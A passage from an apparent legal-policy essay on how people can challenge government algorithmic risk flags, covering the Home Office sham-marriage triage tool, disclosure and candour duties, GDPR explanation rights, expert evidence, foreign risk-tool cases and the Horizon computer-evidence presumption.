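In November 2020, PLP asked the Home Office whether it used such a model and whether the model considered nationality. It also asked for any equality and data protection assessments and internal guidance. The Home Office replied within three weeks but blacked out the risk factors. It relied on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for material whose release would be likely to harm crime prevention or immigration control. The exemption applies only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

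In January 2021, PLP asked the Home Office to review its decision. It received an answer in June and complained in September to the Information Commissioner, who regulates freedom of information. The Commissioner sided with the Home Office in July 2022 (ICO, *Home Office*, 2022). PLP then appealed to the First-tier Tribunal. At that stage, the Home Office released the age-difference and shared-travel factors, having decided that the public should be able to understand any indirect discrimination based on age.

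The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal in February 2023 after reading the remaining risk factors, which PLP could not see. It accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but did not think the risk factors would help anyone understand it, because registrars' referrals could have a similar effect. This reasoning is not very convincing, because the fail rates compare couples whom registrars had already referred, so the risk factors should help to explain what happened to those couples afterwards.

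The tribunal also thought that other legal routes, such as judicial review and the data protection right to information about automated decisions, reduced the need for disclosure. But it separately said the process was not solely automated, because officials investigate after a fail. The Home Office could use that point to argue that the data protection right did not apply. PLP also argued that exemptions for immigration and crime largely removed the right in these cases. The Upper Tribunal agreed that the lower tribunal should have dealt with those exemptions, but didn't think the omission had affected the result.

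PLP had more trouble getting the numbers behind the graph. The First-tier Tribunal thought the Home Office probably held them, but PLP had originally asked for copies of "assessments", so the tribunal treated the request for the underlying data as new. The Upper Tribunal also refused to consider the data, because the Commissioner had forgotten to rule on it, which left no decision to appeal against. A claimant would do better to ask at the start for the number of referrals, fails, manual reviews, reversals and confirmed sham marriages, by nationality and month.

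The Upper Tribunal dismissed PLP's appeal in February 2024, 39 months after the original request. It had to decide only whether the First-tier Tribunal had made a legal error, and did not reassess whether secrecy was justified.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The Home Office argued that people who organise sham marriages would use the risk factors to avoid detection. They could coach couples, falsify details or choose partners who were likely to pass. For example, an organiser who knows that a large age gap counts against a couple could match people of similar ages. The Home Office also feared that organisers who exploit vulnerable people would charge them for advice on how to avoid detection.

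Tomlinson replied that people cannot change some characteristics and that others are expensive to change. PLP was not asking how much weight each factor carried, so a couple could not know whether another flight together would turn a fail into a pass. The Home Office had also released three factors, and nobody had produced evidence that anyone exploited them.

The Upper Tribunal was not persuaded. It held that a tribunal can predict harm without a past example. It also thought the professors had focused on couples who change their own behaviour and said less about lying or about criminal networks that choose who marries whom.

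That is a fair criticism, but age difference seems to be one of the easiest factors for such a network to exploit, and the Home Office released it anyway. So Tomlinson's proposal to assess the risk of releasing each factor separately seems sensible. The tribunals may have had good reasons to protect the other five factors, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing what those factors are.

The argument about cheating is much weaker for most of the other records in the table. An organiser would gain little from learning how many fails officials had reversed or how long they spent on each case.

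### Did an official review every fail?

PLP wrote to the Home Office on 16 February 2023, two weeks after losing in the First-tier Tribunal, and threatened a separate judicial review of the tool itself. It argued that the tool appeared to discriminate indirectly by nationality and that the Home Office had neglected its duty to promote equality. It also alleged that the secrecy around the tool broke data protection rules.

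Under the Immigration Act 2014, the Home Secretary decides whether to investigate a couple, and officials can decide on the minister's behalf. The Home Office's equality assessment seemed to suggest that some fail results led to an investigation without manual review. PLP also argued that, if so, the minister had unlawfully handed the decision to an algorithm. In that case, a couple would not have to prove that an official relied too much on the flag, because no official would have made the decision.

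According to the Legal Action Group, the Home Office replied that officials had reviewed every fail since "at least the end of 2021". This doesn't show what happened between April 2019 and then, or how thorough the reviews were.

The Home Office also disclosed that the tool now used six risk factors instead of eight. PLP did not learn when or why this had changed, or whether the six included any of the original eight. The parties were therefore arguing about an outdated list when the Upper Tribunal heard the appeal in January 2024.

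The results by nationality may have changed too. openDemocracy reported a later PLP finding that couples with an Albanian partner were almost twice as likely to face investigation as couples with a Bangladeshi partner, the next-highest group. The earlier graph showed similar failure rates for four nationalities. The two sets of figures may measure different things, but a claimant who used the old graph to describe the current tool could easily be wrong.

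PLP said it hoped to settle the matter without going to court. The threatened judicial review does not appear to have produced a judgment, so it remains undecided whether the tool unlawfully discriminated or took over the minister's decision.

### Secret, technical or too complicated

*Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, by Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, describes three reasons why a court may struggle to understand an automated system. All three apply to the marriage tool.

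Intentional opacity means someone has deliberately hidden how the system works, as the Home Office did with the risk factors. A court can overcome this by ordering disclosure. Illiterate opacity means only people with technical skills can understand the material. If PLP received the tool's code, its lawyers would probably need an expert to explain it. Intrinsic opacity means the system's reasoning is hard for anyone to follow, even with full access. The Home Office says a larger value for one risk factor does not necessarily make a fail more likely, because the model combines all of them. An expert might therefore have to run the model on many invented couples to find out how it behaves.

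Disclosure and expertise don't help if the record no longer exists. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of the scheme that let EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office ran automated checks of tax and benefits records to look for proof of residence but kept no record of them, so nobody could audit them. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) mention poor record-keeping as a possible reason for government secrecy about algorithms. Some records may never have been held in one place, or the officials who understood them may have left.

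### The duty of candour

Once Dina, the dressmaker, starts a judicial review, the Home Office owes the court a duty of candour. It must give a full and accurate account of the relevant facts, and must explain its reasoning if the documents don't already do so. The duty lasts throughout the proceedings, and Dina has a similar one. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that English judicial review usually relies on this duty instead of making each side hand over its documents.

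This may be Dina's best chance of learning what the official saw, but the Home Office decides what is relevant. The *Citizens UK* case concerned unaccompanied children in France who wanted to come to Britain. The French authorities had asked British officials to explain their refusals more fully, and the officials declined, partly because fuller reasons might lead to legal challenges. The High Court did not learn this. In 2018 the Court of Appeal found a "serious breach" of the duty of candour, although not necessarily a deliberate one.

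Relevance also depends on what Dina argues. If she complains only that the official ignored £5,000 of her income, the Home Office could reasonably leave out the "complex" label. She should therefore mention the label in her claim, which she can do only if she knows about it. The Canadian judge in *Mehrara* likewise linked the relevance of an officer's working notes to what the applicant had pleaded.

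Even an honest official may be wrong about whether they relied on the label, because they may not have noticed its influence. The Home Office would better inform the court by disclosing refusal rates for labelled and unlabelled applications, if it has them, but it may argue that other people's cases are irrelevant to the applicant's.

### Three months to sue

A claimant must apply for judicial review promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim first arose. A court can allow more time if there is a good reason.

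Suppose the Home Office refuses Dina's visa on 1 March. She asks for her personal data a week later and learns about the label in early April. She then asks how often officials refuse labelled applications, and in early May the Home Office declines to say. She can ask it to review that answer, but she has only until about the end of May to apply to the court, and PLP waited five months for one such review and nearly eight for another.

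A flagged person may have to sue before she has the evidence, and a judge may then call her claim speculative. She can ask the court to order disclosure before she sues, but Tomlinson and colleagues say such applications rarely succeed. Couples who failed the marriage triage before the end of 2021 are in a worse position, because the normal time limit for challenging their investigations had long expired when the Home Office confirmed in 2023 when manual review had become mandatory.

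### Calculators that the courts opened

English courts have ordered public bodies to disclose calculation tools in several cases. Maxwell and Tomlinson think these rulings show how ordinary administrative law can reduce secrecy about algorithms, although none of the tools was a triage system.

In *Ames* (2018), a criminal defendant challenged the amount the Legal Aid Agency had offered to pay his lawyers. The agency had used a calculator but refused to disclose it. The High Court called this refusal "untenable" and held the offer invalid because the calculator was a very important part of the decision.

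In *Eisai* (2008), a drug company wanted to test a model that the health service's advisory body had used to judge whether the company's drugs were worth their cost. The body would not provide a version that the company could fully run. The Court of Appeal found this procedurally unfair and was not persuaded by arguments about confidentiality and expense. A working version matters because it lets the company change an assumption and see whether the answer changes. Dina could test the visa rules in the same way by entering £20,000 instead of £15,000.

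In *Savva* (2010), a council used a mathematical tool to calculate a disabled person's care budget. The Court of Appeal held that the council's duty to give reasons required it to explain the tool. This would take some work, but the court thought fairness required it.

These rulings would help Dina most if the Home Office admitted that the label contributed to her refusal, because in each case the public body had clearly used the tool to reach its conclusion. The Home Office says that its visa label only determines who handles the application, so it could argue that there is nothing to explain. The tools in these cases were also not designed to catch people who lie, so the courts did not have to consider the argument about cheating that defeated PLP.

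### Information that a person can use

EU law gives people a more specific right. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises a ruling on what this means.

An Austrian phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her information that suggested, despite the refusal, that her credit was very good. An Austrian court suspected that this information didn't describe the assessment the phone company had relied on.

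The EU Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her an algorithm would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be more useful.

An explanation of this kind could have solved Dina's problem in one sentence: "Your trip would cost 12% of your recorded income of £15,000, and an income of at least £18,000 would have made your application non-complex." She would have seen that £5,000 of her income was missing, without needing the software's code or learning anything about other applicants.

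Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The EU Court held that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. A country cannot exclude all trade secrets from the right. The procedure is somewhat like the one in PLP's case, in which the tribunals read the secret risk factors. But PLP asked for public disclosure, whereas CK wanted an explanation of her own score, which is less likely to help other people cheat.

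In its judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union records that an expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended giving CK a list of other scores so that she could check the explanation. The list would cover scores that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers. It could show whether the company had used the method it described. Under the EU Court's approach, a regulator or judge could examine other people's data in private if CK was not entitled to see it.

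A court in the German city of Wiesbaden applied the ruling on 19 November 2025. The claimant had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and SCHUFA had sent the bank a score of 85.96% for the claimant. The bank treated this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. According to PPC Land, the court decided that SCHUFA's general description of its scoring was not enough. SCHUFA had to rank the factors by their effect on the claimant's score, and explain how changes in them would alter it and why 85.96% counted as risky. It could still keep its mathematical formula and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the data protection regulator to act against SCHUFA, but allowed an appeal.

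### Is the right circular?

A person can demand this explanation only if the score counts as an automated decision. Under the SCHUFA test, that depends on whether the score strongly influenced what someone else did. The organisation that used the score usually holds the evidence of that influence, so a person may have to prove the influence before they can see the evidence.

In a case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. The company could use such scores to refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments. Two years later, the man asked the credit agency for an explanation. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to provide one, and a lower court upheld the order, reasoning that businesses paid the agency for its scores and that a score was a decisive factor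 in how they then dealt with a customer.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's judgment on 11 June 2026. The lower court had not established that the company had made a particular decision about the man, how much the score had influenced that decision, or how the decision had affected him, and the possibility of influence was not enough. The company could also use an internal score, so even proof that it had refused to let him pay by invoice would not necessarily show that the external score was responsible.

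The marriage tool would raise a similar problem under this test. A couple's right to an explanation could depend on how often officials investigate after reviewing a fail, which the Home Office knows and the couple does not. If officials reviewed 100 fails and investigated 98 of the couples, that would be some evidence that the fail largely determines the outcome. The argument would be much weaker if they investigated only 40.

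The right is only partly circular, though, because the explanation and the proof of influence are different information. An explanation of the logic would show Dina why the software flagged her, but not whether the official followed the flag. For that, she needs evidence such as the official's notes or the refusal rates for similar applications with and without the flag. The notes may contain her personal data, but the refusal rates concern other people, so her right of access does not cover them. In practice, she may need evidence of influence from another source to obtain the explanation.

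Relevant evidence sometimes exists outside the case. Bolt published Croydon's refusal rates and daily targets, and openDemocracy obtained national totals for marriage investigations. A person can also request their own score as ordinary personal data without proving that it influenced anyone, although exemptions may apply.

Courts can reduce the problem by asking the organisation that used the score. In the Wiesbaden case, the bank had told the regulator that it requested a score for every application and used it at several stages, so the claimant did not have to discover this alone. LG Bayreuth instead presumed that the score had influenced the decision because the company had paid for it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not accept payment as a substitute for findings about the individual decision. But it annulled the judgment because the lower court had failed to make those findings, not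 because the man had failed to obtain the company's records. A court that investigates now would have to reconstruct what the company did with one credit check in 2019.

Britain's public register of algorithms has a milder version of the same problem. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* is aimed mainly at tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, so an agency that believes its flags have little influence might conclude that it need not publish a record. The Home Office did publish one for its visit-visa routing system, even though it denies that the system makes decisions.

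The EU Court's procedure for trade secrets could also work for evidence of how flags influence officials. An agency could give a judge or regulator its figures on what officials did with flagged and unflagged cases, without first releasing them to the claimant. The judge could then decide whether the flag mattered enough to require an explanation. This would work only if the agency had recorded which cases it flagged and what officials did with them.

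## How do judges assess technical evidence about a risk tool?

Even if the Home Office gives Dina's lawyers everything they ask for, including refusal rates for applications with and without the "complex" label, the judge still has to work out what the figures mean. The judge will probably have to do this without help from a statistician, because English courts rarely allow expert evidence in judicial review. They make an exception for evidence of a technical mistake that no competent expert would defend. Courts in other countries have ruled on risk tools, but mostly on easier questions than whether officials followed the tools too closely.

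### Why experts are rare

A party to a civil case in England needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, which must be reasonably required to resolve the dispute. Leggatt and Carr (2018), in *The Law Society v. The Lord Chancellor*, explained why expert evidence seldom meets this condition in judicial review. The court decides whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was correct, so it usually needs only the material the official had and some evidence of how the official reached the decision. An expert's opinion that the official got the answer wrong does not address the question before the court.

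The traditional list of admissible evidence comes from the 1981 case *Powis*. It covers what the official had available, facts that the official's legal power depended on, whether the procedure was proper, and bias or other misconduct. A screenshot of Dina's label would fit the first category. A study of how officials in her office respond to that label is harder to place. Her lawyers could argue that it concerns how the official reached the decision, and Leggatt and Carr accepted that the list is not exhaustive.

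The government pays many criminal defence solicitors by a formula that counts pages of prosecution evidence. In 2017 it cut the maximum count from 10,000 pages to 6,000, arguing that a costs judge's ruling had pushed up spending by letting solicitors count more electronic material. Officials had estimated the effect of the ruling at £33 million, but they did not show their analysis to the people they consulted. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked an economist, Abigail Adams, to examine the analysis.

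Adams criticised the officials' methods, and the government's experts disputed only one minor point. She also did her own analysis, which found no significant rise in costs beyond the existing trend. The judges, Leggatt and Carr, admitted her criticisms as evidence but excluded her analysis, because it was not their job to decide whether the ruling had raised costs and they could not resolve a dispute between econometricians about her methods.

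Judges ask whether a technical mistake is "incontrovertible" once an expert has explained it. If it is, the decision may be irrational even though no judge would have spotted the mistake without help. If another qualified expert rationally disagrees, the argument fails, and so does the justification for admitting expert evidence at all. According to the Law Gazette, the court quashed a cut that the Law Society had challenged because the consultation had been unfair and the government had irrationally relied on flawed statistics.

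This exception suits some complaints about risk tools. For example, an analyst might train a model on past refusals, then claim that its accuracy at predicting refusals proves that it predicts overstaying. An expert could explain that mistake in a page. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Lord Sales (2024) expects challenges to automated decisions to fit the exception.

Excessive dependence fits it less well, because an official who gives a label too much weight hasn't calculated anything. An expert could be more useful if the Home Office had justified keeping a tool by saying that officials often override it, since override rates are weak evidence of independent judgement. But discrediting that justification would not prove that Dina's official followed the flag.

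Timing is another difficulty. Leggatt and Carr said that claimants should normally ask to use an expert when they file the claim. They excused the Law Society's delay because the importance of the officials' analysis became clear only when the government filed its evidence three months later. But they criticised the Law Society for serving its expert's report without warning and for telling the court that the argument about admitting it would take five minutes. Dina may also have to wait for the Home Office's evidence before she knows what her expert should examine.

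### What an expert on dependence would have to show

Dina's expert would have to estimate how officials treat similar applications without the label, and show that any difference in treatment does not arise because the labelled applications are weaker. The expert would also need a reason to think that the estimate applies to the office that refused her, at the time of the refusal. The judge would have to decide the legal question of whether the label displaced the judgement that the law requires.

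Two competent experts could easily disagree. Suppose officials refuse 51% of labelled applicants and 4% of the others. Dina's expert compares people with similar incomes, jobs and travel histories, and the gap falls from 47 percentage points to 12. The Home Office's expert also adjusts for the results of extra checks, and the gap falls to 3 points.

Neither expert has necessarily made a mistake. The label triggers the checks, so the second method leaves out any effect the label had through them. That may be reasonable if the complaint is that the word "complex" swayed officials, but it would understate the label's total effect. The Home Office's expert could add that officials read bank statements not described in the database, so even the last 3 points might reflect weaker evidence.

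The two experts would probably also disagree about whether research from other settings applies. Dina's expert might cite research on Kentucky judges who changed some bail decisions after receiving recommendations. The Home Office's expert could reply that those judges had only a few minutes on the telephone and worried about releasing someone dangerous, whereas a visa official has a file to read.

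Under the Law Society ruling, a reasonable disagreement of this kind would defeat an argument that the decision was irrational. The ruling may apply somewhat differently to fettering of discretion, which is a separate ground, but the judge would still have to assess two conflicting reports. Sales thinks courts may have to let lawyers cross-examine experts on automated systems, or direct the parties to agree a statement of how the system works. Cross-examination would make the case far more expensive, and an agreed statement would help less if the disagreement is about how officials behave.

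The Home Office may need an expert too if it argues that it would have refused Dina anyway. In the Law Society case, the government wanted to use its experts, if the court admitted their evidence, to argue that a flaw in the process would have made no difference.

### Prisoners, benefit claimants and shopkeepers

Three disputes from outside Britain show how much a case can depend on who has the data and who has to prove what. They concern tests used in Canadian prisons; SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system; and ALERT, which American officials use to find shops that misuse food benefits.

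| Case | Who had the data | Who bore the burden | What the court could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ewert* | The prison service | The prisoner | What the service had done to check its tools |
| SyRI | The state, which withheld the risk model | The state, which had to justify intruding on private life | The safeguards in the legislation |
| ALERT | The agency had card records, and the shop had its own accounts | The shop | Particular transactions and the shop's explanations |

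Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Because he had brought an ordinary civil action, the trial judge could hear experts in person, and preferred Ewert's expert. The Federal Court of Appeal nevertheless ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results or were likely to.

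The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in Ewert v. Canada (2018). By law, the prison service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The service had known of concerns about its risk tools since 2000 but had not done the research needed to resolve them. Ewert, a prisoner, therefore won on this point without proving that the tools were biased, although the court rejected his constitutional claims. To prove bias, he would have needed data on many other prisoners, which the service was much better placed to collect.

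Judges can assess how an agency responded to a warning much more easily than whether its tool is accurate. The closest general duty in English judicial review is probably the *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries, which Sales suggests could include examining a system for bias. A claimant might try to extend this duty to officials' dependence on a tool. In 2017 the Home Office rejected Bolt's warning about confirmation bias without offering data on how officials behaved, which is a little like the Canadian prison service's failure to do its research. But the Canadian service had a specific statutory duty stricter than *Tameside*.

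In the SyRI case, the District Court of The Hague had even less technical evidence. SyRI combined data from public bodies to identify people for possible investigation for benefit fraud and similar offences. The Dutch state withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. It also told the court that the system was fairly simple, but the court could not check this without seeing the model.

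The court instead examined the legislation that authorised SyRI. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the state had to justify its interference with people's private lives. In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance, partly because it did not make the use of SyRI sufficiently transparent and open to checking. The judges saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, especially since officials had used it in poorer neighbourhoods, but they did not find that it had discriminated.

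Secrecy weakened the Dutch state's case, whereas it had protected the Home Office against PLP's freedom of information request. The claimants challenged the whole scheme, so the state had to show that its safeguards were adequate. A British claimant could make a similar argument under the Human Rights Act, but the Dutch ruling would not bind the judge. That ruling also concerned the system's effect on private life and did not decide how far investigators depended on its results.

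American shopkeepers receive a much fuller hearing. People on low incomes can buy food with benefits held on an electronic card, and some shops illegally exchange those benefits for cash. The Department of Agriculture uses its ALERT system to search card transactions for suspicious patterns, such as several purchases from one account in a short time or purchases that are unusually large for the type of shop. Officials investigate and may ask the owner to explain a list of suspicious transactions. A shop that has exchanged benefits for cash even once normally faces permanent disqualification.

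The owner can then sue for a fresh hearing in federal court. The judge can receive new evidence and decides whether the violations occurred, so the owner doesn't need to prove that an official depended too heavily on ALERT. An official who copied the computer's answer might still be right about the violations.

The owner, however, must show that the violations probably did not happen. The patterns that prompted the investigation also serve as evidence. The department can disqualify a shop based on its transaction data without catching anyone handing over cash, and judges often rule for the government before trial if the owner offers only general explanations. The fresh hearing therefore may not be an independent check on the flag.

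*Euclid Market v United States*, a 2023 appeal, concerned how much evidence an owner needs. The department had permanently disqualified a convenience store in St Louis. The store sued, and after a trial without a jury, the judge decided that it had not met its burden of proof. The federal appeals court agreed that the store bore the burden but held that the law did not require evidence about every transaction on the government's list. It sent the case back for the judge to reconsider.

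The owner of a small shop is unlikely to remember why one customer spent $70 at 5.02 and another $65 at 5.09 two years ago. But the owner may have wholesale invoices that could show the shop bought enough food to account for its sales. A shop that exchanged a lot of benefits for cash would have needed less stock. The invoices don't explain any particular purchase, but they could be better evidence than a vague memory of each one.

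None of these courts had to measure how much a flag had changed officials' decisions, so their rulings offer little guidance for a case like Dina's, where the law gives the decision to an official and the complaint is about how the official made it.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party using computer evidence to show that the machine had worked properly, but Parliament repealed it around 2000.

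Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of evidence from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system, the Law Gazette reports. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act to quash such convictions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

In principle, a defendant can rebut the presumption that software was working correctly. The Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on its output must prove that it was. But a subpostmaster who saw only an unexplained shortfall on a screen had little chance of finding the fault, because the Post Office and its supplier controlled the technical records.

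The government blamed the injustices on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption could not stop someone from misleading a court, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. That is partly right, but the presumption made the missing records more damaging, because defendants needed them to raise a doubt that the prosecution would then have to answer. BCS, the professional body for computing, told the government that the presumption was increasingly unfit, according to Computer Weekly.

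The civil courts later examined Horizon much more thoroughly, when a large group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court found serious faults in the system after a long trial in which experts for both sides analysed technical records and gave evidence. Judges can therefore resolve difficult disputes about software, but this case required group funding and far more disclosure and cross-examination than an ordinary judicial review allows. Computer Weekly has reported the trial judge's warning that the current rules have no simple replacement.

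Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice took evidence until April 2025. In February 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). A revised version, which came before the House of Lords in March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

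Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which a committee of judges and lawyers makes for criminal courts. Citing a letter from the minister, he said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He added that criminal justice continued to function in both countries.

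The bill became law in spring 2026 without the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included possible rules to encourage lawyers to comply with existing conditions for computer evidence. The committee had been considering making this change in the part on hearsay, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not amend that part. In its *12 June 2026 minutes*, the committee also accepted that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the committee could improve the procedure for challenging it but could not abolish the presumption.

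Removing the presumption that a computer worked properly would help Dina only a little, because the system in her case did. It correctly applied its test to the £15,000 that a clerk had entered. A machine-learned model can also run as its designers intended and still produce a score that predicts nothing useful. The presumption would be more relevant to a fault like the one that gave Allegheny's hotline workers incorrect scores.

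The reforms are also mainly about criminal trials. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot asked whether the government would change the civil rules too, according to Parallel Parliament. Even if it did, a judge in judicial review would still normally accept an official's uncontradicted statement that they had considered the whole application, because believing the official doesn't require presuming that a computer worked.

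### Who should examine the tool?

Tomlinson and colleagues describe Lord Sales's 2019 proposal that a judge could send computer code to a neutral "algorithm commission" or an independent expert, who would report back to the court. In 2024 Sales raised the idea again as a possible way to deal with faults that affect many people. A commission could read confidential code without publishing it, and a claimant would not have to find and pay a specialist.

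But the commission could not tell from the code alone how much officials depend on a flag. It would also need data on their decisions, and perhaps permission to run an experiment. Even neutral experts could disagree about whether to adjust for extra checks, and a single expert might choose one method without telling the judge that another reasonable expert would have chosen differently. To reduce the risk that the judge depends on the commission much as the official depended on the flag, the report should give results with and without the adjustment, and the parties should be able to question its author.

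A commission would also cost money, and judges would need to understand its reports. Probable Futures, in a submission by academics on computer evidence in criminal cases, warned that the necessary expertise and judicial training could be expensive. These costs are easier to justify when a tool affects thousands of people than when a case concerns one refused visa.

A cheaper option is to require the agency to audit its own tool and give the results to the court under its duty of candour. Tomlinson and colleagues describe audits in which researchers send a system repeated queries or create artificial users. An outsider who tried this with invented visa applications could face prosecution, but the Home Office could safely test such applications on a copy of the tool. These tests would show what triggers a label. To learn how officials respond to labels, the Home Office would also have to run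 a trial in which some labels are hidden from them.

The main objection is that the duty of candour probably does not require a public body to do new research. An agency would also be investigating itself, and could choose a test too small to find anything. Timing may also be a problem, since Sales notes that judges have disagreed about whether the duty begins before a claim or usually only when the court lets the claim proceed. He favours the earlier date for automated systems, because claimants need the information to show that they have an arguable case. A court could reasonably ask an agency for existing test results at that stage, but a new test lasting several months would have to come later.

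The proposal that could have the greatest effect is to shift the burden to the agency that holds the data. Sales suggests that if there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the agency to explain how the system works and what results it produces. Courts already draw conclusions when a party is silent about something only it knows. In one of his examples, an environmental group said that having to provide security for legal costs would end its case, but the Privy Council did not accept this argument because the group had not disclosed whether its supporters could pay.

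Sales also raises a stronger version, in which a court would presume that a decision is unlawful if the agency cannot explain the system that made or assisted it. This would discourage agencies from buying tools they don't understand. But it would often give the wrong answer as a test of dependence, because an official might ignore a score the agency can't explain and decide the case carefully, or blindly follow a simple checklist that the Home Office can explain perfectly.

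Under the milder version, courts could also overturn sound decisions. If the agency in the earlier example lost every case because it could not produce comparison data, officials would have to redo 51 decisions, although the flag had changed only six. The Supreme Court also warned in *A* (2021) that courts are poorly equipped for statistical inquiries into whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. If the agency did produce its data, the judge would still have to conduct that inquiry, even with the burden shifted.

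A more limited rule would avoid some of these problems. The claimant would first have to produce some evidence that officials depended on the flag, such as identical reasons given to people with different circumstances. The agency would then have to disclose what it knows about how officials use the flag, but the claimant would still have to prove the case overall. The claimant would need more initial evidence than under the German presumption about credit scores.

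The weakness of this rule is that an agency could protect itself by never collecting the data. A court could therefore draw an unfavourable conclusion when an agency had received a credible warning and had no good reason for failing to investigate. By that standard, the Home Office would have struggled to explain its lack of data on the streaming tool after 2017. A small council that had bought a tool six months earlier and received no complaints would have a much better excuse.

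## Can the flag itself be challenged, and what happens to the decisions that followed it?

Dina could complain about the "complex" label, the refusal that followed it, or both. The label might be unlawful because the office used a forbidden criterion, and the refusal because the official never read her bank statements. Either complaint can succeed without the other, since an official can misuse a lawful label, and an official who checks a file because of the applicant's nationality may still find a real forgery.

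If Dina attacks the label, she doesn't have to prove what the official was thinking. But she could win and still have no visa.

### Is a flag only an internal step?

An agency can argue that a flag has no legal effect and that a court should wait for the decision itself. The Home Office's description of its visa label, as a way to match files with officials of the right grade, supports that argument. In practice, a court that heard complaints about every rating would also spend much of its time on people who had received their visas, since Croydon rated more than 23,000 visit applications in two months and granted about four-fifths of them.

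The argument is weaker when the flag itself has consequences. Couples who fail the marriage triage have to wait longer to marry even if officials later clear them. EU law can also treat a score as a decision if officials depend on it heavily enough.

A New Zealand case tested a similar argument about a computer-generated record. In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked the Ministry of Justice for a report of his criminal convictions. A software fault had replaced the date of each conviction with the date of the sentence. Yorston applied for judicial review, but the High Court held that it had no jurisdiction because filling in the report was "wholly administrative" and "essentially mechanical". The judge relied on earlier cases in which agencies had merely accepted applications for processing. An agency could easily compare sorting visa files to accepting those applications.

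The Court of Appeal of New Zealand disagreed in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). The ministry managed the system, and police and judges used its data every day, including for sentencing. The court considered the report a product of executive power that "must be amenable to review". It agreed with an earlier judge that courts can review "mechanistic" decisions and that the question is how far the review should go.

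That helps people who want to challenge a flag, but the court left the limits of review for another case. The ministry had already corrected the report, so the court dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. Its remarks on reviewability did not affect the result, so a later court may not feel bound by them. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused to hear a further appeal (*Yorston v Attorney-General*, 2026), also because the errors had been corrected.

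In *Automation under review* (2026), the law firm Simpson Grierson expects future challenges to focus on how agencies design, test and correct automated systems. That seems plausible, but Yorston's complaint was unusually simple because a conviction date is either right or wrong. A court could also see that Dina's recorded income was wrong, but would find it much harder to decide whether a trip costing 10% of someone's income should make an application "complex".

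The case also shows that a correction may achieve little. The ministry corrected Yorston's report by deleting the column of conviction dates, but it was still considering what to do about the software at the time of the High Court hearing. The Court of Appeal found it "concerning" that two kinds of report from the same system contained errors, but it could not take the matter further.

Yorston also alleged that officials had used a record of 19 convictions against him, nine of which a court had quashed, at a family meeting about the custody of his children and in his partner's firearms licence case. The court had no copy of that record and could not examine the allegation. It pointed out that New Zealand's privacy law has a procedure for correcting records, separate from judicial review of a decision based on a wrong record. If Dina challenged only her label, the Home Office could likewise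 correct her income and say the dispute was over, while the refusal remained in place. She should therefore challenge the refusal too.

### A plot of land in Turkey

A harder problem arises when an agency selects someone unlawfully and then finds a real reason to act against them. The Dutch municipality of Almelo checked whether people on welfare had assets abroad. It started with people who had a foreign nationality, had been born abroad or had lived there, or whose parents had. It narrowed the list using holiday habits and signs of fraud, then concentrated on 238 people with ties to Turkey. It eventually investigated 20 people, all Turkish nationals. It did not use a scoring algorithm to select them.

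A Turkish law firm found one man listed in the land register as the owner of a 332-square-metre building plot and had it valued at about €23,000. He and his wife confirmed to an investigator that they had owned it since 1995. Almelo stopped their welfare payments because the land took them over the asset limit.

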